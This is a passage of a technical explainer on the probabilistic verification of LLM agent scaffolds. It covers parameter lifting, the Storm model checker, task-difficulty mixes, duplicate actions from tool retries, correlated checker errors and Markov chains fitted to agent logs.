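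Splitting the range limits how far the copies can disagree. If *y* is between 0.4 and 0.5, both copies must lie in that half, and success is between 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The other half gives the same bounds. Further splitting gives:

| Pieces | Lowest bound | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.275 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.2625 |
| Exact | 0.24 | 0.25 |

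Four pieces are enough to prove that the success probability is at least 0.22. The probability is also at least 0.24 everywhere, but splitting further can't prove this, because the piece that starts at *y* = 0.4 always has a lower bound slightly below 0.24.

### Parameter lifting

Parameter lifting applies this idea to chains of any shape. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, introduced it with an example of the same form, a biased coin that has to land heads and then tails. For a box of rates, the method works as follows:

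1. Give each state its own copy of every parameter that occurs there.
2. Replace the copies in each state by a choice of actions, one for each combination of lower and upper ends. A state with *k* parameters gets 2ᵏ actions.
3. Compute the lowest and highest success probabilities of the resulting MDP.
4. If the lowest meets the requirement, the box is accepting. If the highest fails it, the box is rejecting. Otherwise, split the box and repeat.

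When each state has two outcomes and one parameter, as in the retry loop, the MDP in the third step represents an interval chain, so value iteration with the sorting step can solve it. Every box has the same states and transitions, so a tool only has to replace the numbers when it moves to the next box.

The second step considers only the ends of each range, which is enough even though the copies can take values in between. If every copy is fixed except one, in state *s*, the success probability from *s* is *f*/(1 − *g*), by the geometric series. Here *f* is the probability of reaching the target from *s* without returning to *s*, and *g* is the probability of returning to *s* first. Both *f* and *g* are linear in the remaining copy, and a ratio of two linear functions either never falls or never rises, so its extremes are at the ends of the range. The copies can therefore be moved to suitable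 ends one at a time without lowering a maximum or raising a minimum.

The proof depends on several conditions:

- The region is a box that includes its boundary, so that each rate can take its extreme value whatever the others are.
- All rates in the box are graph-preserving.
- Within each transition probability, no parameter has a power above 1. Expressions such as *p*, 1 − *p* and *pa* are allowed, but *y*² is not. Junges and colleagues extend this to certain fractions.
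- For expected cost, every run must reach the target with probability 1 throughout the box.

Simplifying a chain too much can easily break the third condition. If a modeller merged the two steps of the "done" example into one transition with probability *y*(1 − *y*), lifting would evaluate it at *y* = 0.4 and *y* = 0.6, which both give 0.24, although the true maximum is 0.25. Quatmann and colleagues simplify chains before lifting, but they eliminate only states whose outgoing probabilities contain no parameters.

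Lifting is exact for the uncapped retry loop because *p*, *a* and *b* each occur in a single state. It is also exact for success within three attempts, where the copies of each rate do not conflict.

When copies do conflict, the bounds can be loose but still useful. In the running example in Quatmann and colleagues' paper, lifting gives an upper bound of 47/60, or about 0.783, on a probability whose true maximum is 0.629. This bound is enough to prove that the probability never exceeds 0.8.

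Splitting also resolves the earlier case of a checker with unknown strictness, where *p* = 0.6, *a* is between 0.70 and 0.95, and *b* always equals *a* − 0.65. In a parametric chain, the modeller can replace *b* with *a* − 0.65, so that *a* occurs in two states with opposing effects. Halving the range of *a* at 0.825 gives lower bounds of 0.857 and 0.805. One split therefore proves the 80% guarantee, which could not be proved using separate intervals for *a* and *b*.

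### Scaffolds with choices become games

A parametric MDP has unknown rates and a choice of action in some states, such as whether to retry or call a more expensive model. Lifting adds a second kind of choice, between the lower and upper ends of each rate's range. To separate the two kinds of choice, Quatmann and colleagues insert an intermediate state after every action. One player chooses the action in the original state, and the other then sets the rates in the intermediate state. The result is a two-player stochastic game, which standard methods such as value iteration can solve.

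If the requirement must hold for every policy, both players try to violate it, and the game is no harder to solve than an MDP. If the designer chooses the policy, the players have opposite aims, and the value of the game is the highest success probability the designer can guarantee under the worst rates in the box.

In the earlier example, one model solves only coding tasks, the other solves only writing tasks, and the share of coding tasks is between 0.1 and 0.9. The designer moves first in the game, and either model guarantees a success rate of only 0.1. Splitting the range at 0.5 produces two games, and the writing model guarantees 0.5 in the lower half while the coding model guarantees 0.5 in the upper half. This proves that for every mix of tasks in the range, one of the models succeeds at least half the time. To benefit, the designer has to find out which half the real mix is in.

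Showing that each set of rates has a good policy is different from showing that a single policy is good for all of them. A favourable result for an unsplit box establishes both, because the winning policy works against every rate in the box. Favourable results for separate pieces of the box establish only the first, since each piece may need a different policy. Jansen and colleagues note that finding one memoryless policy for all rates is theoretically harder.

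### Lifting compared with exact solvers

The alternative to lifting is to use a solver for polynomial inequalities to check whether the box contains a violating point. The modeller gives the solver one equation per state for its success probability, the limits on the rates, and the negation of the requirement. If the solver proves that this system has no solution, the box is accepting. In the "done" example, no *y* between 0.4 and 0.6 satisfies *y*(1 − *y*) < 0.24, so the solver can settle the borderline case that splitting never could. If the modeller computes the solution function first, the state equations are no longer needed and the rates are the only unknowns.

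This method is exact, but Jansen and colleagues say it does not scale beyond a few parameters. They compare it with lifting on two small benchmarks. The first is Herman's algorithm, in which five processes use coin flips to recover from a faulty state. The chain has 33 states, 276 transitions and one parameter. Lifting covered 64% of the parameter range within milliseconds, but only another 2% in the rest of an hour. The exact method covered at least 99% within 15 seconds. Lifting probably did worse because the single parameter occurs in many states with opposing effects, which is the worst situation for lifting.

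On the second benchmark, a 178-state, two-parameter model of a fault-prone circuit, lifting did better than the exact method. The survey describes lifting as almost always superior across benchmarks, and recommends it when the conflicts between copies are minor or when there are at most about 15 parameters. Either method should work for the retry loop, since it has three parameters and a simple formula. A chain in which one rate recurs in dozens of states is a better candidate for the exact method.

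The number of parameters matters more to lifting than the number of states. Quatmann and colleagues ran lifting until it had classified 95% of the parameter space. For the expected cost of a protocol that resends lost messages, a model with two unknown rates and 20,744 states needed 195 boxes and 8 seconds. A version with four unknown rates needed 1.25 million boxes and 46 minutes, although it had only 1,304 states. Their largest successful run was on a model of an anonymity protocol with 45 million states and two unknown rates, which needed 119 boxes and 49 minutes.

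### How hard it is to find a satisfying rate

The existential theory of the reals (ETR) is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The complexity class of the same name contains every problem that can be efficiently translated into ETR. The class contains NP and lies within PSPACE.

Feasibility is complete for this class, meaning that it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. Membership follows from the equations that the exact solver uses. The hardness proof translates polynomials into chains. It first rewrites negative terms, for instance by replacing −*x* with (1 − *x*) − 1. A term such as 2*x*(1 − *y*) then becomes a branch that the chain enters with probability proportional to 2, followed by steps with probabilities *x* and 1 − *y*. After scaling, the polynomial meets its threshold exactly when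 the chain reaches its target with high enough probability. The result holds even for chains without loops whose transitions carry only expressions such as *x* and 1 − *x*. Verifying a region means showing that no rates in it violate the guarantee, which is equally hard.

The problem is this hard only when the number of parameters is unlimited. For a Markov chain with a fixed number, it takes polynomial time. The corresponding question for parametric MDPs was still open when the survey appeared in 2022. A scaffold with three shared rates can therefore be analyzed in polynomial time, however many states its attempt counter creates. This may not be true of a workflow in which every agent has its own rates, unless monotonicity reduces the problem to a single corner.

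Finding one satisfying point is often much easier than the worst case suggests. Random search can handle chains with millions of states but works poorly beyond about ten parameters. For chains with more parameters, Jansen and colleagues describe a method that starts from a guess and replaces the polynomial constraints with linear approximations that are accurate nearby. It solves the resulting linear program, then runs an ordinary model checker at the new point. If the true probability has improved, the search continues from there; otherwise, it repeats with a smaller step. This has worked on chains with hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters. But a failed search does not prove that no satisfying rates exist.

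Feasibility also applies to parameters that the designer controls. Suppose a scaffold has to decide whether to continue or stop but cannot tell which step it is on. It must use the same stopping probability *y* in both steps of the "done" example, so its best choice is *y* = 1/2, which succeeds 25% of the time. If it keeps a counter, it can use a different stopping probability at each step and succeed every time. According to the survey, finding a randomised policy for an agent that cannot fully observe its state is equivalent to finding satisfying rates in a parametric chain, and giving the agent more memory adds parameters.

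### The running example in Storm

Storm reads models in the PRISM language, in which a constant without a value becomes a parameter:

```
dtmc

const double p;   // a draft is correct
const double a;   // the checker accepts a correct draft
const double b;   // the checker accepts a wrong draft

module loop
  // 0 drafting, 1 correct draft, 2 wrong draft,
  // 3 accepted and correct, 4 accepted and wrong
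  s : [0..4] init 0;
  [] s=0 -> p : (s'=1) + 1-p : (s'=2);
  [] s=1 -> a : (s'=3) + 1-a : (s'=0);
  [] s=2 -> b : (s'=4) + 1-b : (s'=0);
  [] s>=3 -> (s'=s);
endmodule

rewards
  s=0 : 1;   // counts attempts
endrewards
```

The first line declares a Markov chain in discrete time. Each line that begins with square brackets gives a condition on the current state, followed by the possible next states and their probabilities. The property `P>=0.9 [F s=3]` expresses the requirement that the loop reaches *accepted and correct* with probability at least 0.9. If the model is in a file called `loop.pm`, the following command checks the box from the corner calculation:

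```
storm-pars --mode verification --prism loop.pm
  --prop 'P>=0.9 [F s=3]'
  --region "0.6<=p<=0.8, 0.85<=a<=0.95, 0.05<=b<=0.12"
```

Storm has six modes for parametric models, two of them experimental. The last column of the table gives the answers that follow from the formulas above:

| Mode | Question about the loop | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Do any rates in the box reach 0.9? | Yes, for example *p* = 0.8, *a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.05 |
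| Verification | Do all of them? | Yes, the lowest value is 0.914 |
| Partitioning | Which parts of the earlier rectangle for *p* and *b* do, at *a* = 0.9? | 43% of the area does |
| Solution function | What is the success probability as a formula? | *pa*/(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*) |
| Monotonicity (experimental) | In which direction does each rate act? | Up for *p* and *a*, down for *b* |
| Sampling (experimental) | What is the value at *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1? | 0.931 |

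Storm typically assumes that all parameter values are graph-preserving, so a range for *b* should not start at exactly 0. However, the confidence interval for a checker with no observed false acceptances does start at 0. In that case, the modeller can start the range at a tiny positive number and analyse *b* = 0 separately, with the false-acceptance transition deleted.

The documentation's example resembles a scaffold. A protocol sends a file in two chunks and tries each chunk up to five times. An attempt succeeds if the message arrives and the acknowledgement gets back. The protocol's failure probability is 1 − (1 − (1 − *pa*)⁵)², where *p* and *a* are the reliabilities of the two channels. A scaffold with two steps, five attempts per step and a checker that never accepts a wrong draft has the same failure probability. For a failure probability of at most 0.01, Storm found *p* = *a* = 0.85,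 which gives 0.0033. The formula shows that any pair with *pa* of at least about 0.653 meets this limit.

The same example shows why partitioning is useful after a failed verification. The requirement that the failure probability be at most 0.99 does not hold everywhere in the region where both reliabilities are between 0.1 and 0.9, because the failure probability is 0.998 when both are 0.1. Partitioning with 19 boxes then showed that the requirement holds in at least 95.3% of the region, and left the remaining 4.7%, near that corner, undecided.

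### Guarantees for separate components

When several components run in parallel, the number of combined states can be the product of the number of states in each. Three agents with 100 states each can have a million states together. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the combined model by verifying each component separately under an assumption about the others, which must itself be verified.

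*Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) extends this method to components with unknown rates. Its models are similar to parametric MDPs, with labels on the actions that let components act together. The simplest rule has two premises. The first component must meet the assumption for all rates in a region *R*₁, and the second must meet the final guarantee for all rates in a region *R*₂, provided that the assumption holds. The combined system then meets the guarantee for all rates that lie in both regions.

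For example, suppose the uncapped retry loop with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 passes its answer to a tool that works with probability *t*, and the task may fail at most 15% of the time. If *p* ≥ 0.5, the loop passes on a wrong answer with probability at most 0.1. The task then fails with probability at most 0.1 + (1 − *t*), so the guarantee holds whenever *p* ≥ 0.5 and *t* ≥ 0.95. If the team replaces the model, it has to recheck only the loop.

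The region found with this rule can be smaller than necessary. With *p* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.92, the task succeeds with probability 0.857 if tool failures are independent of wrong answers, so it meets the requirement even though *t* is too low for the rule. In an example by Mertens and colleagues, the rule proves a guarantee for parameter values up to 0.1, although the combined system meets it up to at least 0.25. A different assumption might give a larger region, but the designer has to find that assumption.

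Mertens and colleagues also prove a rule for monotonicity. If raising a rate never lowers an outcome in any component, it never lowers that outcome in the combined system, whatever order the components act in. A team could then find the worst corner for a large workflow by examining its agents one at a time. The paper leaves an implementation and case studies to future work, so it doesn't measure how much computation the rules save.

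## When one fixed success rate does not describe the model

So far, the retry loop has used a single success rate *p*, known or unknown, for every task and every attempt. But real tasks differ in difficulty, and one attempt can change the conditions for the next. A chain built on the average rate can therefore mispredict both success and cost, even if the team has measured that average precisely.

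### Tasks of different difficulty

Suppose the checker is perfect and the scaffold allows three attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 on every task, a run succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Now suppose that half the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.9 per attempt, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.1. The average rate is still 0.5, but a run succeeds with probability 0.999 on easy tasks and 0.271 on hard ones, which is 0.635 overall. If the number of attempts is unlimited, the mean number needed rises from 2 to 5.56.

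The two cases look the same on the first attempt. They differ later because the tasks that come back for another attempt are mostly hard:

| Attempt | Share of hard tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 0.11 |

With an imperfect checker, the mix also lets more wrong answers through. At *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the uncapped loop succeeds 90% of the time if the rate is 0.5 on every task. With the mix, it succeeds 98.8% of the time on easy tasks but only 50% on hard ones, or 74.4% overall. A team that needed 90% would wrongly accept the loop, even if it knew the average rate exactly.

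Some tasks may be impossible for the model. If a tenth of them have a rate of 0 and the rest a rate of 0.556, the average is again 0.5. The single-rate chain predicts that an uncapped loop with a perfect checker always stops, after two attempts on average. In fact, it runs forever on a tenth of the tasks. (A rate that shrinks to zero fast enough as failures accumulate can have the same effect on a single task.)

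The mean number of attempts can be infinite even if the model can solve every task. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the probability that *k* attempts all fail is 1/(*k* + 1). Every run ends eventually, but the mean number of attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, show that if the density of tasks with success rate *x* is proportional to *x*ᵅ⁻¹ near zero, the probability that *k* attempts all fail eventually falls in proportion to 1/*k*ᵅ. The mean number of attempts needed to succeed is infinite when α is below 1, which they describe as the more common case in earlier measurements of language models. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves the converse, that such a power law arises only if the rates are distributed this way near zero.

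Meir and colleagues propose trying each task once, sending failures to the back of the queue and returning to them later. In the mix of easy and hard tasks, this takes 2 attempts per solved task instead of 5.56, as long as new tasks keep arriving. They prove that no other way of allocating independent attempts solves more tasks with the same number of attempts. The advantage remains with an imperfect checker if *a* is greater than *b*. However, the hard tasks have to wait, and a user with only one task gains nothing.

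### Inequalities for repeated attempts

Let *P* be the success rate on a randomly chosen task, let *p* be its average over tasks, and write E for that average. If attempts at the same task are independent once the task is fixed, then:

- All *k* attempts succeed with probability E[*P*ᵏ], which is at least *p*ᵏ.
- At least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − E[(1 − *P*)ᵏ], which is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

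The proof uses the fact that the curve *x*ᵏ bends upwards, so it never falls below its tangent at *x* = *p*. For every *x* between 0 and 1,

*x*ᵏ ≥ *p*ᵏ + *kp*ᵏ⁻¹(*x* − *p*).

Substituting *P* for *x* and averaging over tasks gives the first inequality, because *P* − *p* averages to zero and the last term vanishes. The same argument with 1 − *P* in place of *P* gives the second. For two or more attempts, equality holds only if all tasks have the same rate.

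Using the average rate therefore overstates how often retrying leads to a success and understates how often every attempt succeeds. In the example, three attempts all succeed with probability 0.365, but a single rate of 0.5 gives 0.125. For two attempts, both errors equal the variance of *P*, which is 0.16 here.

Both inequalities can fail if one attempt influences the next. Suppose the second attempt succeeds exactly when the first fails, and each succeeds half the time. The probability that at least one succeeds is then 1, although the second inequality would limit it to 0.75.

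### How much measured rates vary

Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tested four models on 50 tasks at simulated banks, with eight attempts per task. Half the tasks were single-turn assignments. In the other half, the multi-turn tasks, a simulated employee supplied information and changed instructions along the way. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement. The table compares some of the results with the predictions of a single rate:

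| Model and setting | Pass rate | Passed at least once in eight | Single-rate prediction | Passed all eight | Single-rate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, single-turn | 42.0% | 68% | 98.7% | 24% | 0.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, single-turn | 55.0% | 80% | 99.8% | 32% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.7, multi-turn | 36.5% | 88% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.03% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, multi-turn | 42.5% | 56% | 98.8% | 20% | 0.1% |

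Opus failed every attempt on 8 of the 25 single-turn tasks and passed every attempt on 6. On the multi-turn tasks, Sol had a higher single-attempt pass rate than Grok, but Grok solved far more tasks at least once. A scaffold with a good checker and a high cap on attempts might therefore do better with Grok. With only 25 tasks, this ranking is uncertain.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting accuracy together with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks rather than inconsistency on the same task. For pass/fail results, it equals the variance of *P* divided by *p*(1 − *p*). Rupawalla's figures imply about 0.62 for Opus on single-turn tasks and 0.12 for Grok on multi-turn ones, so a single rate is evidently a much worse description of Opus than of Grok on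 these tasks.

### Average rates and conditional rates

Bart and colleagues' result implies that an interval chain's bounds on success still hold when attempts depend on one another, provided that the success rate stays inside its interval whatever happened before. Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019), in *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, prove this for any closed, convex and rectangular set of probabilities, and also for the expected number of steps. *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2026) uses this result to justify studying only ordinary chains.

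In a capped loop with a perfect checker, the probability that three attempts all fail is the first attempt's failure probability, times the second's given that the first failed, times the third's given that the first two failed. If each attempt's success rate is at least *l* regardless of earlier outcomes, this product is at most (1 − *l*)³.

The condition concerns the success rate given the history, but a confidence interval from pooled runs bounds only the average rate. Suppose a team draws 1,000 tasks from the mix of easy and hard ones, requests one draft for each and finds 500 correct. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.469 to 0.531 and contains the average rate. An interval chain that uses this interval appears to guarantee success within three attempts at least 85.0% of the time. The true figure is 63.5%, because the success rates after one and two failures are 0.18 and 0.11,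 far below the interval. Collecting more data would increase the error, since the false guarantee would approach 87.5%.

Pooling several drafts per task also makes the interval for the average too narrow. If Opus's 200 single-turn attempts were independent, the 95% interval for its pass rate would be about 35% to 49%. Rupawalla resampled whole tasks and obtained 26.5% to 58.0%. A standard formula estimates the equivalent number of independent attempts by dividing the actual number by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With *m* = 8 and ρ = 0.62, this gives only about 38 for the 200 attempts.

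### Errors left in the context

A scaffold often leaves a failed draft in the context, the text the model receives with the next call. The model may then repeat or build on its mistake. If the success rate is 0.6 with a clean context and 0.4 after a failure, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 0.856, compared with 0.936 at a constant 0.6.

In the logs, the success rate falls after a failure whether old drafts in the context are hurting later attempts or the tasks are a mix of easy and hard. A team can tell the two apart by retrying failed tasks with the old drafts removed. If the rate recovers, the old drafts were lowering it and the scaffold should clear the context, although this also discards any useful feedback from the checker. If the rate stays low, the tasks are hard and clearing the context won't help.

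### Retrying an action that already took effect

Returning a chain to its starting state after a failure assumes that the failed attempt changed nothing. This is reasonable for writing a draft but not for making a payment, because the payment may go through even if the confirmation gets lost, and a retry would then pay a second time.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, studied this problem in a simulator. An agent running on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, had to either activate a customer account and send exactly one welcome message, or record an invoice. The simulator injected four kinds of fault: timeouts after the tool had received the request, delayed visibility of a change, partial completion, and conflicts with other changes. Timeouts had a probability of 0.05, 0.20 or 0.35, depending on the fault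 level, and were the most frequent fault at the higher levels.

One version of the agent retried immediately after an error. The other first checked whether the action had taken effect, and attached a key to each request so that the server could recognise a repeat. Both could retry a call at most once. The study comprised 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and version:

| Task and fault level | Success, direct retry | Success, check first | Duplicates, direct retry | Duplicates, check first |
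|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The invoice results show why success rates alone are not enough. With direct retries at the high fault level, 96% of runs ended in the correct final state, but 76% had repeated an action on the way.

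A chain can represent this with an extra state, *done but unconfirmed*, from which a direct retry causes a duplicate. Each task involves three actions. If every timeout causes one duplicate and nothing else causes one, the chance of at least one duplicate at the high level is 1 − 0.65³ = 0.73, close to the observed 72% and 76%. At the low level, the same calculation gives only 0.14, so other faults must also have caused duplicates.

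The evidence is limited. Mansoor and colleagues describe the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but their p-values for customer activation are 0.050 at the low level and 0.062 at the medium one. Success in all 25 runs is also compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. In a separate test on customer activation, an agent succeeded about 80% of the time when it checked and never retried, 72% when it checked and then retried, and 58% when it retried directly. Checking therefore seems to matter more than retrying. It requires an extra read after each ambiguous error and a hand-written test for each kind of action, and it can still fail if the system shows out-of-date information.

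### Checkers that share the model's mistakes

Different models sometimes make the same mistake. In one Bank-World task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returns and charge the processing fees. The agents charged the fees twice in 27 of the 32 attempts, including some with each of the four models. In 23 attempts, the customer received the same wrong amount, $14,597.89 instead of $14,942.09. Rupawalla did not have the models check one another's work on this task, but a majority vote among their answers would have chosen the wrong amount.

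Repeating a check may not help either. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that runs the same redaction tool twice on a file. If the tool misses some personal data the first time, it will miss it again. A failure probability of 0.1 therefore stays at 0.1 after the second run, whereas it would fall to 0.01 if the two runs were independent.

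In the uncapped loop with *p* = 0.6, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the probability of success is 0.938. Requiring a draft to pass two independent checks would raise this to 0.993. If the checker always repeats its own misses, the probability stays at 0.938 even with the second check.

The checker may also struggle with the same tasks as the model. Suppose the model's success rates are again 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.1 on hard ones, *a* is 0.9 on both, and *b* is 0.02 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones. Pooling one draft per task gives *p* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.182, from which the single-rate chain predicts a success probability of 0.83, when the true figure is 0.67. However many drafts were labelled, the labels would reveal this error only if they were separated by difficulty.

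### New models and new tasks

Both the mix of tasks and the model can change. If the share of hard tasks rises from 50% to 70%, the probability of success within three attempts falls from 0.635 to 0.489 with the same model. A new model version may do better on some tasks and worse on others. Confidence intervals from old data do not account for either change, so the team has to collect new data.

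An attacker can also choose the tasks. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot affect the failure rates of the tools in their model, and they leave testing this assumption to others. A checker that misses 2% of ordinary errors could miss nearly all errors designed to get past it.

### Splitting states and widening intervals

The most direct fix is to give each type of task its own states and rates. In the example, the chain first branches to *easy* or *hard* with probability 0.5 each, then runs a separate retry loop for each type. This gives the correct 0.635. If the task mix changes, the team only has to update the branching probabilities.

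Splitting tasks by type leaves fewer observations for each rate and requires someone to identify the types. If tasks still vary within a type, the same error remains on a smaller scale.

A team that cannot identify types can instead split by history, using separate rates for the first, second and third attempts. These rates, 0.50, 0.18 and 0.11, also give a success probability of 0.635. With 1,000 runs, about 500 would reach the second attempt and 410 the third. Joint 95% intervals for the three rates would guarantee a success probability of about 0.57, which is valid, unlike the higher guarantee of 0.85. It holds only for the same task mix, because the later rates depend on which tasks remain. Teams that fit chains to recorded runs can use statistical tests to detect such dependence. If a test fails, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends dividing the runs into groups before pooling their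 counts.

Widening the interval to cover every task requires no new states. With an interval from 0.1 to 0.9, the guarantee holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks, but it falls to 0.271 because every task might be hard. The lower end is also difficult to justify from data, because no finite sample can show that every untested task has a success rate of at least 0.1.

### Bounding the share of tasks that meet a requirement

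A guarantee can cover most tasks rather than every task. Badings (2025), in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. If only the set of possible parameter values is known, one can guard against the worst case. If the values follow a probability distribution, one can bound the probability that a requirement holds.

The scenario approach does the latter without knowing the distribution. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) defines the satisfaction probability as the probability that randomly drawn parameter values meet the requirement. For a scaffold, each draw can be a task with its own *p*, *a* and *b*, so the satisfaction probability is the share of tasks on which the scaffold is reliable enough.

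In the simplest version, a team samples *N* tasks, computes the success probability on each and takes the lowest as its guarantee. With confidence β, a share of at least (1 − β)^(1/*N*) of all tasks meets the guarantee. This is because fewer than a share η of all tasks can meet it only if every sampled task came from the best η of them, which has probability at most ηᴺ. Setting ηᴺ equal to 1 − β gives the formula. With 59 sampled tasks, at least 95% of all tasks meet the guarantee with 95% confidence.

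If the team fixes the requirement in advance, some sampled tasks may fail it. If 20 of 100 sampled tasks fail, Badings and colleagues' second theorem gives 90% confidence that at least 65.4% of all tasks meet the requirement. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound also applies, because each sampled task either meets the requirement or doesn't. It gives a stronger lower bound of about 74%.

The number of samples does not depend on how many states or parameters the chain has. Badings and colleagues applied the method to a drone model with 900 random parameters, far more than parameter lifting could handle.

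However, they assume that the parameter values are known for each sample, whereas a task's success rate has to be estimated from repeated attempts. Suppose the requirement is 90% success within three attempts with a perfect checker, which needs a success rate of at least 0.536 per attempt. Eight attempts at a task can show this with 95% confidence only if all eight succeed, since with seven successes the lower confidence bound is 0.529. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) account for this estimation error by learning an interval MDP for each sampled environment. They then combine the uncertainty within and across environments into one guarantee for a policy in unseen environments.

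The scenario approach gives no guarantee about the remaining tasks. If at least 80% of tasks succeed with probability at least 0.9, the guaranteed overall success probability is only 0.72. The sampled tasks must also be drawn independently from the same mix of tasks that the scaffold will be used on.

### Bounds that hold under any correlation

Another option is to use only the probability of each failure and assume nothing about how failures are related. Solko-Breslin and colleagues do this for agents that handle sensitive files. They write the condition for a leak as a logical formula and find the highest leak probability over all joint distributions with those individual probabilities.

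In one example, file A is sensitive with probability 0.9, and the agent redacts it with a tool that fails with probability 0.1. The agent then combines the result with file B, which is sensitive with probability 0.2, and sends it to an outsider. If the events are independent, the leak probability is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive and B is not, and the leak probability is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks any action with a leak probability of 0.3 or more would allow this one if it assumed independence.

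The exact calculation needs a variable for every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probabilities of single facts and pairs. The resulting problem is polynomial in size, and its solution never underestimates the risk. They tested the method on command-line tasks with a risk limit of 0.2, using random input probabilities and the exact worst-case bound to define which actions should be blocked. The method blocked all of those actions and no others, while a simulation that assumed independence blocked only 60% of them. The experiment therefore measures how closely each method approximates the exact bound, and gives little evidence of how often real agents leak data.

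In the retry loop, retries do not raise a lower bound of this kind. If each of three attempts would succeed on half of all tasks, the probability that at least one succeeds could be as low as 0.5, because all three might succeed on the same half. This bound is still higher than the 0.271 from the wide interval because it uses the average success rate.

The bounds also weaken as a run gets longer. If each of 20 steps fails with probability 0.05, the probability of at least one failure is 0.64 under independence, but the upper bound that assumes nothing about correlation is 1. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge this drift towards 1 as their method's main limitation. The method can tighten the bound if two failures are known to be independent or positively correlated, but users then need evidence about the correlation as well as the rates.

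## What has been built and measured for language-model agents

Most of the rates so far have been invented, but a few teams have estimated rates for agents by fitting a whole chain to recorded runs or by measuring one part of a scaffold.

### Turning logs into states

The retry loop's states come from its code. An agent that chooses its own next step has no such list, and its log is just a sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, a program that builds the states from these logs. It takes a set of traces, each the record of one run with a final label of success or failure, and works in four steps:

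1. Describe each logged step by numbers. Simple rules can record the type of tool, whether the step is a retry and any error code. A sentence encoder, which turns text into vectors, can process the agent's written reasoning instead.
2. Group similar steps into clusters, which become the transient states. Ward's method starts with every step in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. The program picks the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, which is high when steps are close to their own cluster and far from the next one.
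3. Count the transitions between clusters and from clusters to the two endings.
4. Add 1 to every count, then divide by the row's total.

With *m* clusters, a transition that the agent made *k* times in *n* departures from a state gets the estimate (*k* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 2). This Laplace smoothing stops a transition from getting probability zero just because it never occurred in a small sample. It also noticeably changes the estimates for rarely visited states. In one of the paper's chains, with six clusters, the estimated probability of succeeding directly from a "wait" state is 0.057, although the corresponding count is one success in 27 visits, a raw frequency of 0.037.

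Smoothing also gives every state some chance of ending the run, so a fitted chain stops with probability 1 and cannot represent an agent that gets stuck forever. Runs still going when the recording stopped add transitions to the counts but no ending, which lowers the estimated chance of stopping, though never to zero.

The clusters can only reflect what the log contains. In the retry loop, the log shows drafts and verdicts but not whether a draft is correct. A chain fitted to this log would have a single checking state that leads to success with probability *pa*, to failure with probability (1 − *p*)*b*, and otherwise back to *drafting*. The chain would have the right overall success probability, but a designer could not use it to predict the effect of a stricter checker, because it does not separate *p*, *a* and *b*.

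### Intervals for the fitted chain

TraceToChain computes two kinds of interval for each transition probability. The first is a Bayesian credible interval. Its prior treats all distributions over a state's successors as equally likely, and adding the observed counts gives a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Each probability then has a beta distribution, and two of its quantiles are the ends of the interval. For the "wait" state, the 95% interval is 0.007 to 0.153.

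The other kind of interval comes from the bootstrap. The program randomly draws whole traces, with replacement, to form a new set of the original size. It assigns each step to the nearest existing cluster and refits the chain. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the estimates gives the interval. Because the bootstrap keeps each trace whole, it accounts for dependence between steps in the same trace, which the Dirichlet calculation does not. Keeping the clusters fixed leaves out uncertainty about the states themselves. The program can also recluster each time, which gives somewhat wider intervals.

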